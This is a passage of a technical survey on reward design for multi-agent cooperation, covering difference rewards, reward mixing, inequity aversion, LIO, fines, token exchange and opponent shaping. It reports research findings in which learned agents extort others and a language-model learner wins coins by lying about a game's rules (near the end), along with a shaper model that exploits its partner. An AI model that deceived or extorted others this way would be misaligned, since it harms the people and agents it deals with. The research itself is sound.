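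On Pigou's two roads, a difference reward that takes the agent's absence as the default does what a toll is meant to do. The reward is −2x for the congested road and −1 for the road with a fixed travel time. The VCG mechanism, an auction rule, charges bidders on the same principle.

The choice of default can still affect how well agents learn. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes an alternative called the aristocrat utility, which replaces the default with an average over the agent's actions, weighted by how often it currently takes each one. If U runs Fast half the time, average welfare is −0.5, so Fast scores −2.5 and Clean scores +2.5.

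In a Markov game, an action also changes what happens later. Wolpert and Tumer handle this by resetting everything the action influences, including later states, to a fixed value. The resulting history need not be physically possible, because the proof only requires the second term to be independent of the action. This method avoids simulating how the world would have developed, but it requires knowing what the action influenced, and Wolpert and Tumer used only a rough estimate of that in their own experiments.

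Difference rewards do not solve the problem of the two polluters. With Clean as the default, U1's difference reward for running Fast alongside U2 is 2 − (−1) = 3, so training encourages U1 to keep running Fast. Under the theorem, an agent can't gain from a change that lowers welfare, but two agents can still get stuck if they would have to change together to raise it.

### From data packets to aircraft

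Wolpert and Tumer tested difference rewards on simulated data networks, where the usual method sends each packet along the lowest-cost path for that packet. This can raise the cost for everyone, as they show with a road example. Six travellers, split over two highways, each have a cost of 83. After the city builds a short connecting road, their selfish choices settle at a cost of 92 each. In the simulated networks, the cost per packet was up to 32% higher with lowest-cost routing than with agents that used difference rewards. These agents avoided most outcomes like the one in the road example, even though they had less information about the network's current load.

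In *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, Tumer and Agogino (2007) applied difference rewards in a NASA simulator of United States air traffic. Each agent controls a point that flight plans pass through and sets how many miles apart aircraft must stay as they approach it. A larger gap relieves crowding further along the route but delays the aircraft behind. The system's score is a weighted sum of penalties for delay and for sectors over their official capacity, so a score closer to zero is better.

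An exact difference reward needs one extra simulation per agent, so 20 agents need 21 simulations for every learning step. To avoid this, Tumer and Agogino also had agents estimate the missing term from running averages of past aircraft counts. With 300 aircraft and two congested areas, the results were:

| What agents learned from | Simulations used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No learning, best of many random policies | 2,100 | −639.0 |
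| Shared system score | 2,100 | −412.6 |
| Exact difference reward | 2,100 | −277.0 |
| Estimated difference reward | 2,100 | −232.5 |
| Exact difference reward | 44,100 | −219.9 |

The estimate did nearly as well as the exact version with a twentieth of the computation. In their tests, individual rewards cut congestion by up to 45% compared with a shared reward. In a follow-up, *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow*, Tumer and Agogino also let agents hold aircraft on the ground and reroute them, and the reduction reached 80%.

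These gains are large, but the experiment had no self-interested agents. One authority runs all the control points, and the score does not depend on which airline suffers the delays. Difference rewards helped here because each agent could see the effect of its own choices.

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, November 2026) confirms the benefit in simulation and shows how hard the estimates can be to make. Moghaddasi trained eight agents, a mix of ground crews, bulldozers and aircraft, in a simulator that can replay any step with the same random events but without one agent's contribution. With difference rewards computed from these replays, the burn score, which measures how much burned and for how long, fell from 26.6% to 20.9%.

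The more common approach is to train a neural network to predict the team's return and calculate each agent's credit from its predictions. In this test it did no better than a shared reward. The networks predicted team returns well, with an R² of about 0.9, but the credit calculated for individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. Credit is a small difference between large predicted values, so a modest error in those values can be much larger than the credit itself.

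The polluters' problem also occurs here in reverse. When two crews treat the same cells in the same way, each gets zero credit, because the cells would have been treated without it. Moghaddasi mentions D++, a method for tasks that need several agents at once. It checks whether the score changes when imagined copies of an agent are added, whereas the ordinary method removes the agent. *COSAC* (2026) instead fits separate terms for pairs of agents. In a two-agent game whose result depends on the combination of their actions, this raised the share of the variation in reward that the model explained from 18% to 64%. With better estimates, a designer could see that the two polluters jointly cause the damage, but neither polluter would gain by being the first to stop.

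Replays also require more computation as teams grow. Exact difference rewards take 1 + K evaluations per episode for K agents. *Look Back* (2026) tested a method that takes 1 + 3K evaluations but learns more from each episode. With the same total number of evaluations, the method beat difference rewards for teams of 8 and 20 agents and roughly matched them for teams of 60.

### Adding a share of the others' rewards

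A simpler approach needs no counterfactual at all. The designer adds the other agents' rewards to the agent's own, multiplied by a weight w:

r̂ᵢ = rᵢ + w · Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ

U then learns from a reward of 5 − 8w for Fast and 2 for Clean, so it switches to Clean once w exceeds 3/8. The threshold is the same in the two-way game, whatever the other agent does, because choosing Fast over Clean always gives an agent 3 more and the other agent 8 less.

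A weight that is just high enough for this game will be wrong in others. If Fast reduces D's reward by h, welfare rises when U gives up Fast whenever h is above 3, but U gives it up only when w · h is above 3. At w = 1/2, U keeps choosing Fast when the harm is 4 or 5. At w = 2, U gives up Fast even when the harm is only 2 and Fast would leave the pair better off. Only w = 1 leads to the right choice for every h, and only if both agents' rewards are on the same scale.

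Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, use a closely related weight to measure how hard cooperation is to achieve in a game. They add α times social welfare to each player's payoff and find the smallest α that makes a social optimum a Nash equilibrium. To do this, they divide a player's gain from deviating from the optimum by the resulting loss in social welfare, and take the highest ratio. For U this is 3/5. Since social welfare includes the player's own payoff, α corresponds to w = α/(1 + α), which gives 3/8 again.

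In a Prisoner's Dilemma with n players, where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises each other player's by b, the selfishness level is c / (b(n − 1) − c). With U's numbers, c = 3 and b = 8, the level falls from 0.6 for two players to about 0.1 for five, because each player who cooperates then helps four others. In a public goods game, where players pay into a pot that an organiser multiplies and divides equally, the level rises with the number of players. If the organiser doubles the pot, the level is 0.5 with four players and 0.98 with a hundred.

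For some games, including a version of the tragedy of the commons, the selfishness level is infinite. This happens when players can adjust their actions smoothly. Close to the optimum, taking slightly more gives a player a definite gain but barely reduces social welfare, so the ratio of gain to loss has no upper limit. The upstream firm in Scheid and colleagues' model has the same problem. With weight w on its neighbour's losses, it expands until c₁′(q₁) + wα = p, where α is now the damage per unit. It still produces too much at any w below 1.

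Reward mixing changes only the numbers in a training algorithm, and agents don't transfer any reward to each other. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) instead have agents give each other part of their actual rewards. The researchers look for the largest share an agent can keep while cooperation becomes its best choice whatever the others do. In the two-way game, an agent that keeps a share s and gives the rest to the other cooperates when (1 − s)/s is above 3/8, so each can keep up to 8/11 of its reward, or about 73%. In other games, the players must share almost all their reward as their number grows.

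Both agents gain from such a deal, since each moves from −3 to 2. The one-way case offers U no such gain.

Designers can also learn the social part of the reward from examples. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) scores recordings of two agents harvesting apples from a shared tree by how well the group coped with a disruption. The score combines total consumption, the remaining apples, inequality and how long agents went without food. The paper then fits a reward function that ranks the recordings in the same order. Agents exhausted the tree less often when they learned from a mix of this reward and their own. The method avoids setting w by hand, but designers still have to decide what counts as a good outcome.

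### Inequity aversion

In 2018 Hughes and colleagues, who introduced Cleanup, took a different term from behavioural economics, where experiments show that many people will give up money to avoid unequal outcomes. Their agents compare themselves with the others and lose reward for any gap:

r̂ᵢ = rᵢ − (α/(N−1)) · Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − (β/(N−1)) · Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

N is the number of agents and eᵢ is a running total of agent i's recent rewards, in which older rewards count for less. The α term penalizes an agent for having less than others, a kind of envy, and the β term penalizes it for having more, a kind of guilt. The running total helps when harm is slow to appear, as in Cleanup, because an agent can receive the penalty long before the apples run out.

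In a single round, guilt alone can make U choose Clean over Fast. Fast leaves U 13 ahead of D and Clean leaves it 2 ahead, so U's reward is 5 − 13β for Fast and 2 − 2β for Clean, and it chooses Clean once β is above 3/11. Willis and colleagues explain that envy works indirectly, by giving a selfish agent's victims a reason to use their punishment beam on it, which makes selfishness less rewarding.

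But equal rewards can still be low for everyone. In the two-way game, both agents get −3 if both run Fast, so neither feels envy or guilt. An agent that switches to Clean on its own gets −6 and falls 11 behind, and envy makes this worse. Guilt makes mutual restraint stable if the agents reach it, but it doesn't remove the equilibrium in which both run Fast, whereas reward mixing with w above 3/8 does.

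The method also assumes that the agents are alike. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) tested the method in Harvest, a game in which apples regrow only where others remain nearby. Half of the ten agents received a reward of 0.5 per apple, and the other half received 1.5. The low-reward agents fell behind however they behaved, and their envy penalty became so heavy that they stopped moving. The high-reward agents then took the remaining apples. With a related fairness method, low-reward agents learned to attack the high-reward ones because this narrowed the gap between them.

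Demir and colleagues propose three corrections. They rescale each agent's running total to its own range, so that 0 is the worst it has experienced and 1 is the best. They give a stronger fairness term to agents whose actions have larger effects. They also have each agent estimate how others are doing from the agents it can see, so it doesn't need a central record of everyone's rewards. With these changes, both types cooperated in Harvest, and agents in a simpler coin-collecting game took less time than before to learn to leave each other's coins alone.

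The rescaling hides how large a harm is. D's rewards range from −8 to 0, so a loss of 8 becomes a drop from 1 to 0. If Fast lowered D's reward by only 2, the drop would also be from 1 to 0. Agents that compare rescaled totals therefore can't tell serious harm from harm that is worth doing. The designer also still has to set by hand how much stronger each agent's fairness term should be.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, combine fairness with reward mixing:

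u = (α · r_self^ρ + (1 − α) · r_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

At ρ = 1 this formula is a weighted average, and as ρ falls the worse-off agent's reward counts for more. With equal weights, rewards of 1 and 9 give a value of 5 at ρ = 1 and 1.8 at ρ = −1. Their agents apply the formula to future returns, whereas Hughes and colleagues' agents use past ones. In Cleanup and Harvest, agents using the formula earned more in total than inequity-averse agents did, and their rewards were more equal.

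### Leaving options open for others

All these rewards require some record of how the other agents are doing, but the harm often comes later, when an agent has finished its task and another agent needs what it used up. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari et al., 2022) adds a reward term for what others will still be able to achieve. The designer lists tasks that other agents might have, with a probability for each and an estimate of the return they could expect from any state. The acting agent gets extra reward for finishing in a state where those expected returns are high.

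A robot that borrows the only ladder in a building would learn to put it back if the walk reduces its reward by less than the weighted loss to the next user. Unlike a robot penalised for every change to the environment, it would not avoid changes that other people like. D could also benefit, without having to report its losses as they happen. The method's weakness is that it counts harm only to the agents on its list. If the people who wrote the list did not think of D, U has no reason to keep the river clean.

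### Telling and training language models to care

Designers can give a language model a goal in words, and many models already show some concern for others without being told to. It is harder to make that concern respond to actual harm.

GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues (2024), tests this with a shared resource. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches and talk, and then the remaining fish double in number, up to the 100-ton limit. Together the agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, but the stock collapses if it falls too low. Of the 15 models in the study, all but the strongest failed to sustain the resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did much better when prompted to consider what would happen if everybody fished as they did. This prompt is a counterfactual baseline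 in words, and it also covers the case of the two polluters because it changes everyone's action at once.

These models were from 2024, and models that reason better do not necessarily cooperate more. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) found that in repeated public goods games, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series had much more trouble cooperating than some ordinary models. Li and Shirado (2025) found a similar gap in a game where each player either shares its points or keeps them. An OpenAI model without reasoning shared 96% of the time, and a reasoning model shared 20% of the time. A model that works out its own best move in a public goods game will conclude that it should keep its points.

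*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) tested five commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in 3,950 games. In each game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool misses its target of 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. The group does best by contributing nothing when p is below 1/2 and by meeting the target exactly when p is above 1/2.

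Four of the models paid about an equal share at every risk level above zero. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and paying helped nobody. A group that pays its full share at zero risk wastes 120 of its 240 units. Several models correctly identified the strategy with the higher expected payoff but kept paying the same amount. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying its share at high risk, which is what maximizing welfare requires.

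Telling the models that only their own final payoff mattered eliminated most of their payments at zero risk, but removing words like "disaster" did not. The models' default generosity seems to come more from a habit of splitting costs evenly than from estimating how their actions affect others.

Fine-tuning can build concern for others into the model itself. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a small Gemma model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with one of two moral rewards: the sum of both players' payoffs, or a penalty for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. This training could undo a selfish strategy the model had learned earlier, and some of the new behaviour carried over to other simple games. The summed payoff would make U choose Clean, but the penalty would never apply, because D has no move with which to cooperate.

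### When concern for others makes things worse

Even if every agent cares about the total, the outcome can be worse than with selfish agents. For example, suppose two drivers each have a short road outside their house. Each road takes 2 minutes if one driver uses it and 4 minutes each if both do. Each driver can use their own road, or cross a 3-minute link and use the other driver's road.

If both drivers use their own roads, each trip takes 2 minutes. If they are on each other's roads, each trip takes 5 minutes. A selfish driver then goes back to the nearer road, because that cuts the driver's own trip to 4 minutes. The other driver, whose trip now takes 7 minutes, goes back too. Drivers who minimise total time stay on each other's roads, because the first move would raise the total from 10 minutes to 11. Reward mixing also keeps them there once w reaches 1/2.

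Caragiannis and colleagues showed in 2010 that this is a general risk in congestion games, which include such road networks. Each player in their model weighs their own delay against the sum of everyone else's, and the guarantee for the worst equilibrium can weaken as players become more altruistic. If the link takes 4 minutes, drivers who care only about the total can get stuck at 12 minutes when 4 are possible. This ratio of 3 is worse than the limit of 5/2 for selfish drivers when delay rises linearly with traffic.

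This is consistent with Apt and Schäfer's proof that adding more weight on welfare never destroys a good equilibrium. They measure whether some equilibrium is optimal, but agents may still settle in one that isn't. Difference rewards carry the same risk, since they have the same equilibria as a team reward.

A considerate agent also does badly among selfish ones. In the two-way game, a considerate U that meets a selfish D runs Clean and gets −6, while D gets 5. Huynh and colleagues prove something similar for their game. They show that a player who contributes less than another in the same group has a higher expected payoff, unless the catastrophe is certain. When they simulated agents copying higher earners within a single group of six, the model that contributed least took over, and the group reached its target less often. In larger populations with randomly mixed groups, a model that contributed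 exactly its share won at moderate and high risk, probably because low contributors were more often in groups that failed.

Owners have little reason to install any of these rewards. If D is selfish, U's owner gets −3 with a selfish agent and −6 with a considerate one. If D is considerate, the owner gets 5 with a selfish agent and 2 with a considerate one. Either way, the owner gets 3 less with a considerate agent, so the choice of reward function is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. Willis and colleagues make this objection to reward shaping in general, writing that intrinsic motivations "may not be rational to adopt" for independent, self-interested agents.

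An owner sometimes gains when its agents count the harm they do to others. In Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues' traffic simulation, vehicles that counted the delay they caused others also finished their own trips sooner, so a company that owned the whole fleet would have gained from the change. U's owner would not gain, because U's reward doesn't depend on how well D does.

A considerate agent is also easy to deceive. Suppose D loses only 2 from Fast, so the pair is better off with it, and U counts D's reported losses in full. If D reports a loss of 8, U switches to Clean, which gains D 2 and loses U 3. U's owner cannot check the report.

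## Rewards and penalties that learning agents give each other

D can transfer some of its reward to U in return for running Clean. This works even if U is entirely selfish, so D doesn't have to wait for U's owner to install a considerate reward. Switching from Fast to Clean lowers U's reward by 3 and raises D's by 8, so any transfer between 3 and 8 leaves both better off. If Fast lowered D's reward by only 2, D would not offer the 3 that U needs, and U would keep running Fast, which would then be the better choice for the pair.

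The difficulty is that both agents are still learning. In 2020 Lupu and Precup proposed a scheme called gifting, which gives each agent an extra action that sends reward to another agent. Each agent learns when to use this action through ordinary reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues explain that this often fails because a standard learner credits an action only with what follows in the same episode. A gift lowers the giver's own reward at once, but it changes the recipient's behaviour only after many learning updates, usually spread over several episodes. D would give U reward, see U run Fast anyway, and learn to stop giving.

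### Learning what to pay

Yang and colleagues' method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), gives each agent a second neural network alongside its policy. This network, called the incentive function, takes in what the agent observes and what the other agents did, and outputs a reward for each other agent, between zero and a fixed maximum.

In each round of training, the agents play an episode, and every recipient adds the payments to its own reward and updates its policy as usual. The agents then play a second episode with their new policies. Each giver calculates how a slightly different payment in the first episode would have changed the recipient's update, and how that would have changed the giver's own reward in the second. By the chain rule, the gradient is

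∇_η Jᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ (∇_η θ̂ⱼ)ᵀ · ∇_θ̂ⱼ Jᵢ

Here η stands for the parameters of agent i's incentive function, θ̂ⱼ for agent j's policy parameters after the update, and Jᵢ for agent i's own return in the second episode. LIO also subtracts the total reward the agent gave out, multiplied by a weight c.

Suppose D pays x whenever U runs Clean, and U runs Clean with probability θ. U's expected reward is θ(2 + x) + (1 − θ) · 5, which rises by x − 3 per unit of θ. With a learning rate of 0.01, U's next policy is

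θ̂ = θ + 0.01 · (x − 3)

D then expects to lose 8(1 − θ̂). Raising x by 1 raises θ̂ by 0.01 and saves D 0.08. If D's own learning rate is 10 and payments cost it nothing, it raises x by 0.8 after every update. Starting from θ = 0.5:

| Update | Payment x | U's probability of Clean afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.470 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.448 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.434 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.428 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0.430 |
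| 6 | 4.0 | 0.440 |

U moves towards Fast until the payment exceeds 3, then moves away from it. Yang and colleagues prove that, in much the same way, two LIO agents with exact gradients converge to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The result changes when payments reduce D's own reward. If c is 1, raising x by 1 lowers D's reward by 0.5 in the first episode, because U runs Clean half the time, and raises it by only 0.08 in the second, so D never starts to pay. The gain would last beyond the second episode because U's policy stays changed, but LIO's calculation covers only one update ahead.

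Lowering the weight c to 0.1 causes a different problem, because U then never settles on Clean. D raises its offer, x, when U runs Clean less than 80% of the time and lowers it when U runs Clean more often than that. The offer eventually falls below 3, U drifts back towards Fast, and D raises the offer again, so the cycle repeats.

Yang and colleagues found the cost weight hard to set. A weight that was too high drove payments to zero before they had any effect. They also warn that a weight of zero could lead to pointless spending. They used zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.0001 in Cleanup, so paying cost those agents almost nothing. Such low weights make learning easier but remove the check that payments are supposed to provide. If paying were free, D would also bribe U to give up Fast when Fast did only 2 of harm.

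### LIO in Escape Room and Cleanup

In Escape Room, LIO agents came close to the best possible totals, 9 for two agents and 8 for three. Some learned to pull the lever because another agent rewarded them for it. Learners with a gift action sometimes solved the game too, but their results varied widely between runs.

The basic form of LIO reads the other agents' policy parameters directly. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that estimates those policies from behaviour. It solved Escape Room with both two and three agents, but learned more slowly. Even this version needs the other agents' observations and rewards, so D would have to know that U gives up 3. It also assumes that the other agents learn by reinforcement learning.

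In the two-agent version of Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded it for cleaning. Their total reward came close to that of a centrally trained pair. The harvester was also tested with scripted partners at different stages of its training, to see which actions it rewarded. Up to about 35,000 episodes, it gave much more reward for removing waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000, it rewarded misses as well, probably because its real partner had stopped missing and it no longer had misses to learn from.

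A reward also discourages only its recipient from doing harm. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ordinary learner cooperated and the LIO agent defected. Their joint reward was about −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation and −4 for mutual defection.

Victims may also disagree about who should reward U. If ten downstream agents each lost 0.8 from Fast, their total loss would still be 8, but none would gain by giving U a reward of 3 by itself, and each would do best if the others provided the reward.

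### Fines and who collects them

Punishment has the same problem if the punisher loses reward by punishing, because each agent would rather leave it to the others. Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, avoid this by giving the penalty to the agent that imposes it. In each round, an agent chooses its own action and names one to penalise. If its partner took the named action, a fixed amount of reward moves from the partner to the agent.

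Without fines, some of the 100 runs of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma ended in mutual defection. With fines, the learners consistently settled on mutual cooperation after about 500 of 4,000 rounds. A fine of 2 worked best across three two-player games, in which the payoffs ranged from −0.5 to 4. Fines also increased cooperation in groups of up to 128 agents, which the researchers paired at random so that each agent could fine only one other agent at a time.

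But an agent can fine any action, including cooperation, and it keeps the fines. Suppose D names one action each round and fines U 4 for running it. If D names Fast, U gets 1 from Fast and 2 from Clean, so it runs Clean. D then collects nothing and could earn 4 a round by naming Clean instead. If D does that, U gets −2 from Clean and 5 from Fast, so it goes back to Fast. In the only equilibrium of this game, U runs Fast half the time, and a larger fine doesn't change that.

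Schmid and colleagues' learners reached cooperation even though they could fine each other for cooperating, so learners may avoid this trap in practice. A rule that lets D fine U only for choosing Fast would remove the trap, but someone would have to write that rule. Someone would also have to collect the fine, because D can send a payment without help but cannot take one from an agent that refuses.

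### Tokens and reward comparisons

Other schemes give all the agents a common protocol for adjusting one another's rewards. Phan and colleagues developed one called Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE). *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes how its agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x. In the two-way game between U and D, both agents get 2 + 2x if both run Clean. If only one does, it gets −6 + x and the other gets 5 − x. When x is above 3, Clean is the better choice whatever the other agent does.

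The token's value has to scale with the rewards. If every reward in the game were ten times larger, x would have to exceed 30. MATE's standard token is worth 1, and Altmann and colleagues point out that researchers have also used this value for other methods without examining it.

In a method called DRIVE, the rewards and penalties that agents give each other are not fixed in size. An agent that did at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts it from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has calculated from its own reward.

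When U runs Fast and D runs Clean, U earns 5 and D earns −6. If D's average reward is −6, D sends back −6 − 5 = −11. This leaves U with −6 and D with 5, so they have in effect swapped rewards. When the other agent runs Clean, an agent now earns 2 from Clean and −6 from Fast. When the other runs Fast, it earns 5 from Clean and −3 from Fast. Clean would still earn more in both cases if all the rewards were multiplied by ten.

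Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a coin-collecting game with two or four agents, and a version of Harvest with twelve. They ran each method 20 times, with 4,000 rounds of training per run. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in the larger games. The researchers then gradually increased rewards during training to five times their original size in one test, and shrank them to under 2% of it in another. DRIVE's cooperation hardly changed in either. Cooperation under MATE deteriorated in almost every test, in some cases to below the level of ordinary learners, and cooperation under LIO deteriorated in every game except the four-agent coin game. In another test, rewards came close to zero at times, which caused brief dips in DRIVE's cooperation.

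The drawback of this stability is that DRIVE ignores how much an agent gains from doing harm. In the one-way case, if U sends its reward and D answers, U ends up with roughly what D earned. That is −8 for Fast and 0 for Clean, so U learns to run Clean. If Fast caused only 2 units of harm, U would get −2 for it and would still learn to run Clean, even though the pair would be better off with Fast.

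The method also relies on neighbours answering honestly. Since the lowest answer counts, a single neighbour that understates its average can impose a large penalty on an agent that did no harm. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. U must also subtract the penalty from its own reward, and U's owner has no more reason to install a protocol that does this than to install a considerate reward.

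### Influencing how another agent learns

Agents can also influence each other's learning through their ordinary actions, with no payments at all. Researchers call this opponent shaping. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced it with an algorithm known as LOLA. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy θ₁ to raise its return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the other agent's policy θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the next learning step it expects the other to take. This adds a term to its update, proportional to

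(∇_θ₂ V₁)ᵀ · ∇_θ₁∇_θ₂ V₂

The first factor shows which changes in the other agent's policy would benefit agent 1. The second measures how agent 1's policy affects the direction in which the other agent learns.

In the two-way game, the second factor is zero if the agents have no memory, because Fast earns U 3 more than Clean whatever D does. It matters only when agents can respond to earlier rounds, so that U can lose the benefit of D running Clean tomorrow by running Fast today. In the one-way case, the second factor is always zero, because D has no action that affects U. LOLA therefore can't protect D, but LIO can, because it lets D change U's reward.

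Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma whose players remembered one round. Each player got −1 per round if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. With exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in 81% of cases, which means they cooperated at first and then copied the other's last move. These pairs averaged −1.06, while pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98. When a LOLA agent was paired with an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent got −1.28 and its partner got −1.54, so both did better than two ordinary learners.

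In another game, either of two agents can pick up any coin for 1 point, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin was its colour. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour when they could read each other's policy parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate them.

Each LOLA agent also assumes that the other is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. LOLA can even push agents away from stable solutions they have already reached. *LOQA* (2024) lists several repairs, including one that mixes LOLA with a more stable update. The computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, so Piche and colleagues consider LOLA impractical for language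 models.

### Extortion that turns into cooperation

The agent in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) can learn from experience how its actions affect another agent's later behaviour, without reading that agent's parameters. It plays through many episodes while the other agent learns, remembers all of them, and updates its own policy only at the end. Ordinary learners average over a batch of games played in parallel, so any single action barely affects them. The method adds up these small effects over the whole batch, because averaging them would make the signal vanish in large batches.

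Agents trained this way against ordinary learners learned to extort them. In the two-way game, suppose D always answers Fast with Fast, but answers Clean with Clean only half the time. Running Clean lowers U's payoff by 3 now, but raises the chance that D runs Clean next round from zero to a half, which is worth 4 to U. If U cares about the next round almost as much as this one, it does best by always running Clean. U then averages −2 and D averages 3.5. U accepts this because it would get −3 if both ran Fast, although both would get 2 if D always answered Clean with Clean.

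When Meulemans and colleagues let two extortionate agents play each other, both learned to cooperate, because each one's extortion made cooperating more rewarding for the other. Cooperation also emerged in mixed groups of ordinary and learning-aware agents. Groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, because no agent could watch another learn and find out that its behaviour had later consequences.

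This also explains why LOLA led to cooperation when agents looked a few learning steps ahead but failed when they looked further. With many steps, each agent was in effect training against an imagined ordinary learner, so both learned to extort rather than give way.

The same method worked in a simplified two-player Cleanup, in which agents can temporarily freeze each other. Learning-aware agents got ordinary learners to do more of the cleaning. When they played each other, they divided the cleaning more fairly and froze each other less often than agents trained with earlier methods.

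*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma requires none of this special machinery. The agents were networks that can adapt to a partner within a single game of 100 rounds, without changing their weights. They played half their training games against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy, and were not told which they were facing. Under these conditions, ordinary reinforcement learning led them to cooperate.

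To find out why, Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt to fixed strategies and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it. Two such extortioners learned to cooperate when trained against each other. But when the researchers told agents whom they were facing, or removed the fixed strategies, the agents ended up defecting against each other. They no longer had a reason to adapt to their partner during the game, so the partner had no adaptation to exploit, and the pressure to cooperate disappeared.

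### Advantage Alignment and language models

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce opponent shaping to a change in one number. Many reinforcement learning algorithms adjust a policy according to the advantage Aₜ, which is how much better an action at step t turned out than the agent's average. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage with

A*ₜ = Aₜ¹ + βγ · (Σₖ<ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aₖ¹) · Aₜ²

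Aₜ² is the other agent's advantage, and β sets the strength of the shaping. The sum in brackets measures how well agent 1 has done in the game so far.

Suppose U runs Fast half the time in the two-way game. In the current round alone, Fast is 1.5 better than average for U and 4 worse than average for D. If βγ is 0.5 and the sum is +2, A* for Fast is 1.5 − 4 = −2.5, so training discourages it. If the sum is −2, A* is 1.5 + 4 = 5.5, so training encourages it. U learns to treat D well when things have gone well and to retaliate when they have not. Duque and colleagues' agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the version for larger groups, which adds one such term for every other agent.

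Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, so it won't move agents away from a good equilibrium once they reach it. Permanent defection is an equilibrium too, so the term won't help agents leave it.

The method is cheap enough for language models. Piche and colleagues used it to train Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, in a game where two models exchange messages and then divide coins that are worth ten times as much to one of them. Average rewards per round were:

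| What the model learned from | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy model | Greedy model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| The sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Models trained on the sum of rewards did best together, but greedy ones exploited them badly. Advantage Alignment gives up some of the joint gain to protect against this exploitation. An owner who chooses it over greedy training loses only 1.3 if the other side is greedy and gains 11.6 if the other side also uses Advantage Alignment. The owners therefore no longer face a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each has reason to use Advantage Alignment if they expect the other to use it.

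The protection also held against a model trained specifically to beat it. A learner facing a frozen Advantage Alignment model learned to cooperate. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the same kind of learner learned to claim more of the coins by lying about the rules of the game, for instance by insisting that scissors beat rock.

Training was less reliable. Two of eight runs still ended in greedy play, and all three runs of another model, Olmo 3 7B, with the same settings broke down and produced malformed text. The cooperative models also took advantage of partners that always cooperated, earning 44.9 while those partners earned 37.1.

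### When the harmful agent does the shaping

An agent can use shaping just as well to exploit others. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, paired two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One updated its weights after every 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after observing the first through five updates. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where two ordinary learners scored 1 each, the shaper averaged 3.96 and its opponent 0.10.

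This is worse than the extortion of U, which still did better than it would have if both agents had played Fast. The victim here would have earned more by always defecting. The shaper cooperated just enough to keep its partner cooperating, then gradually withdrew its cooperation.

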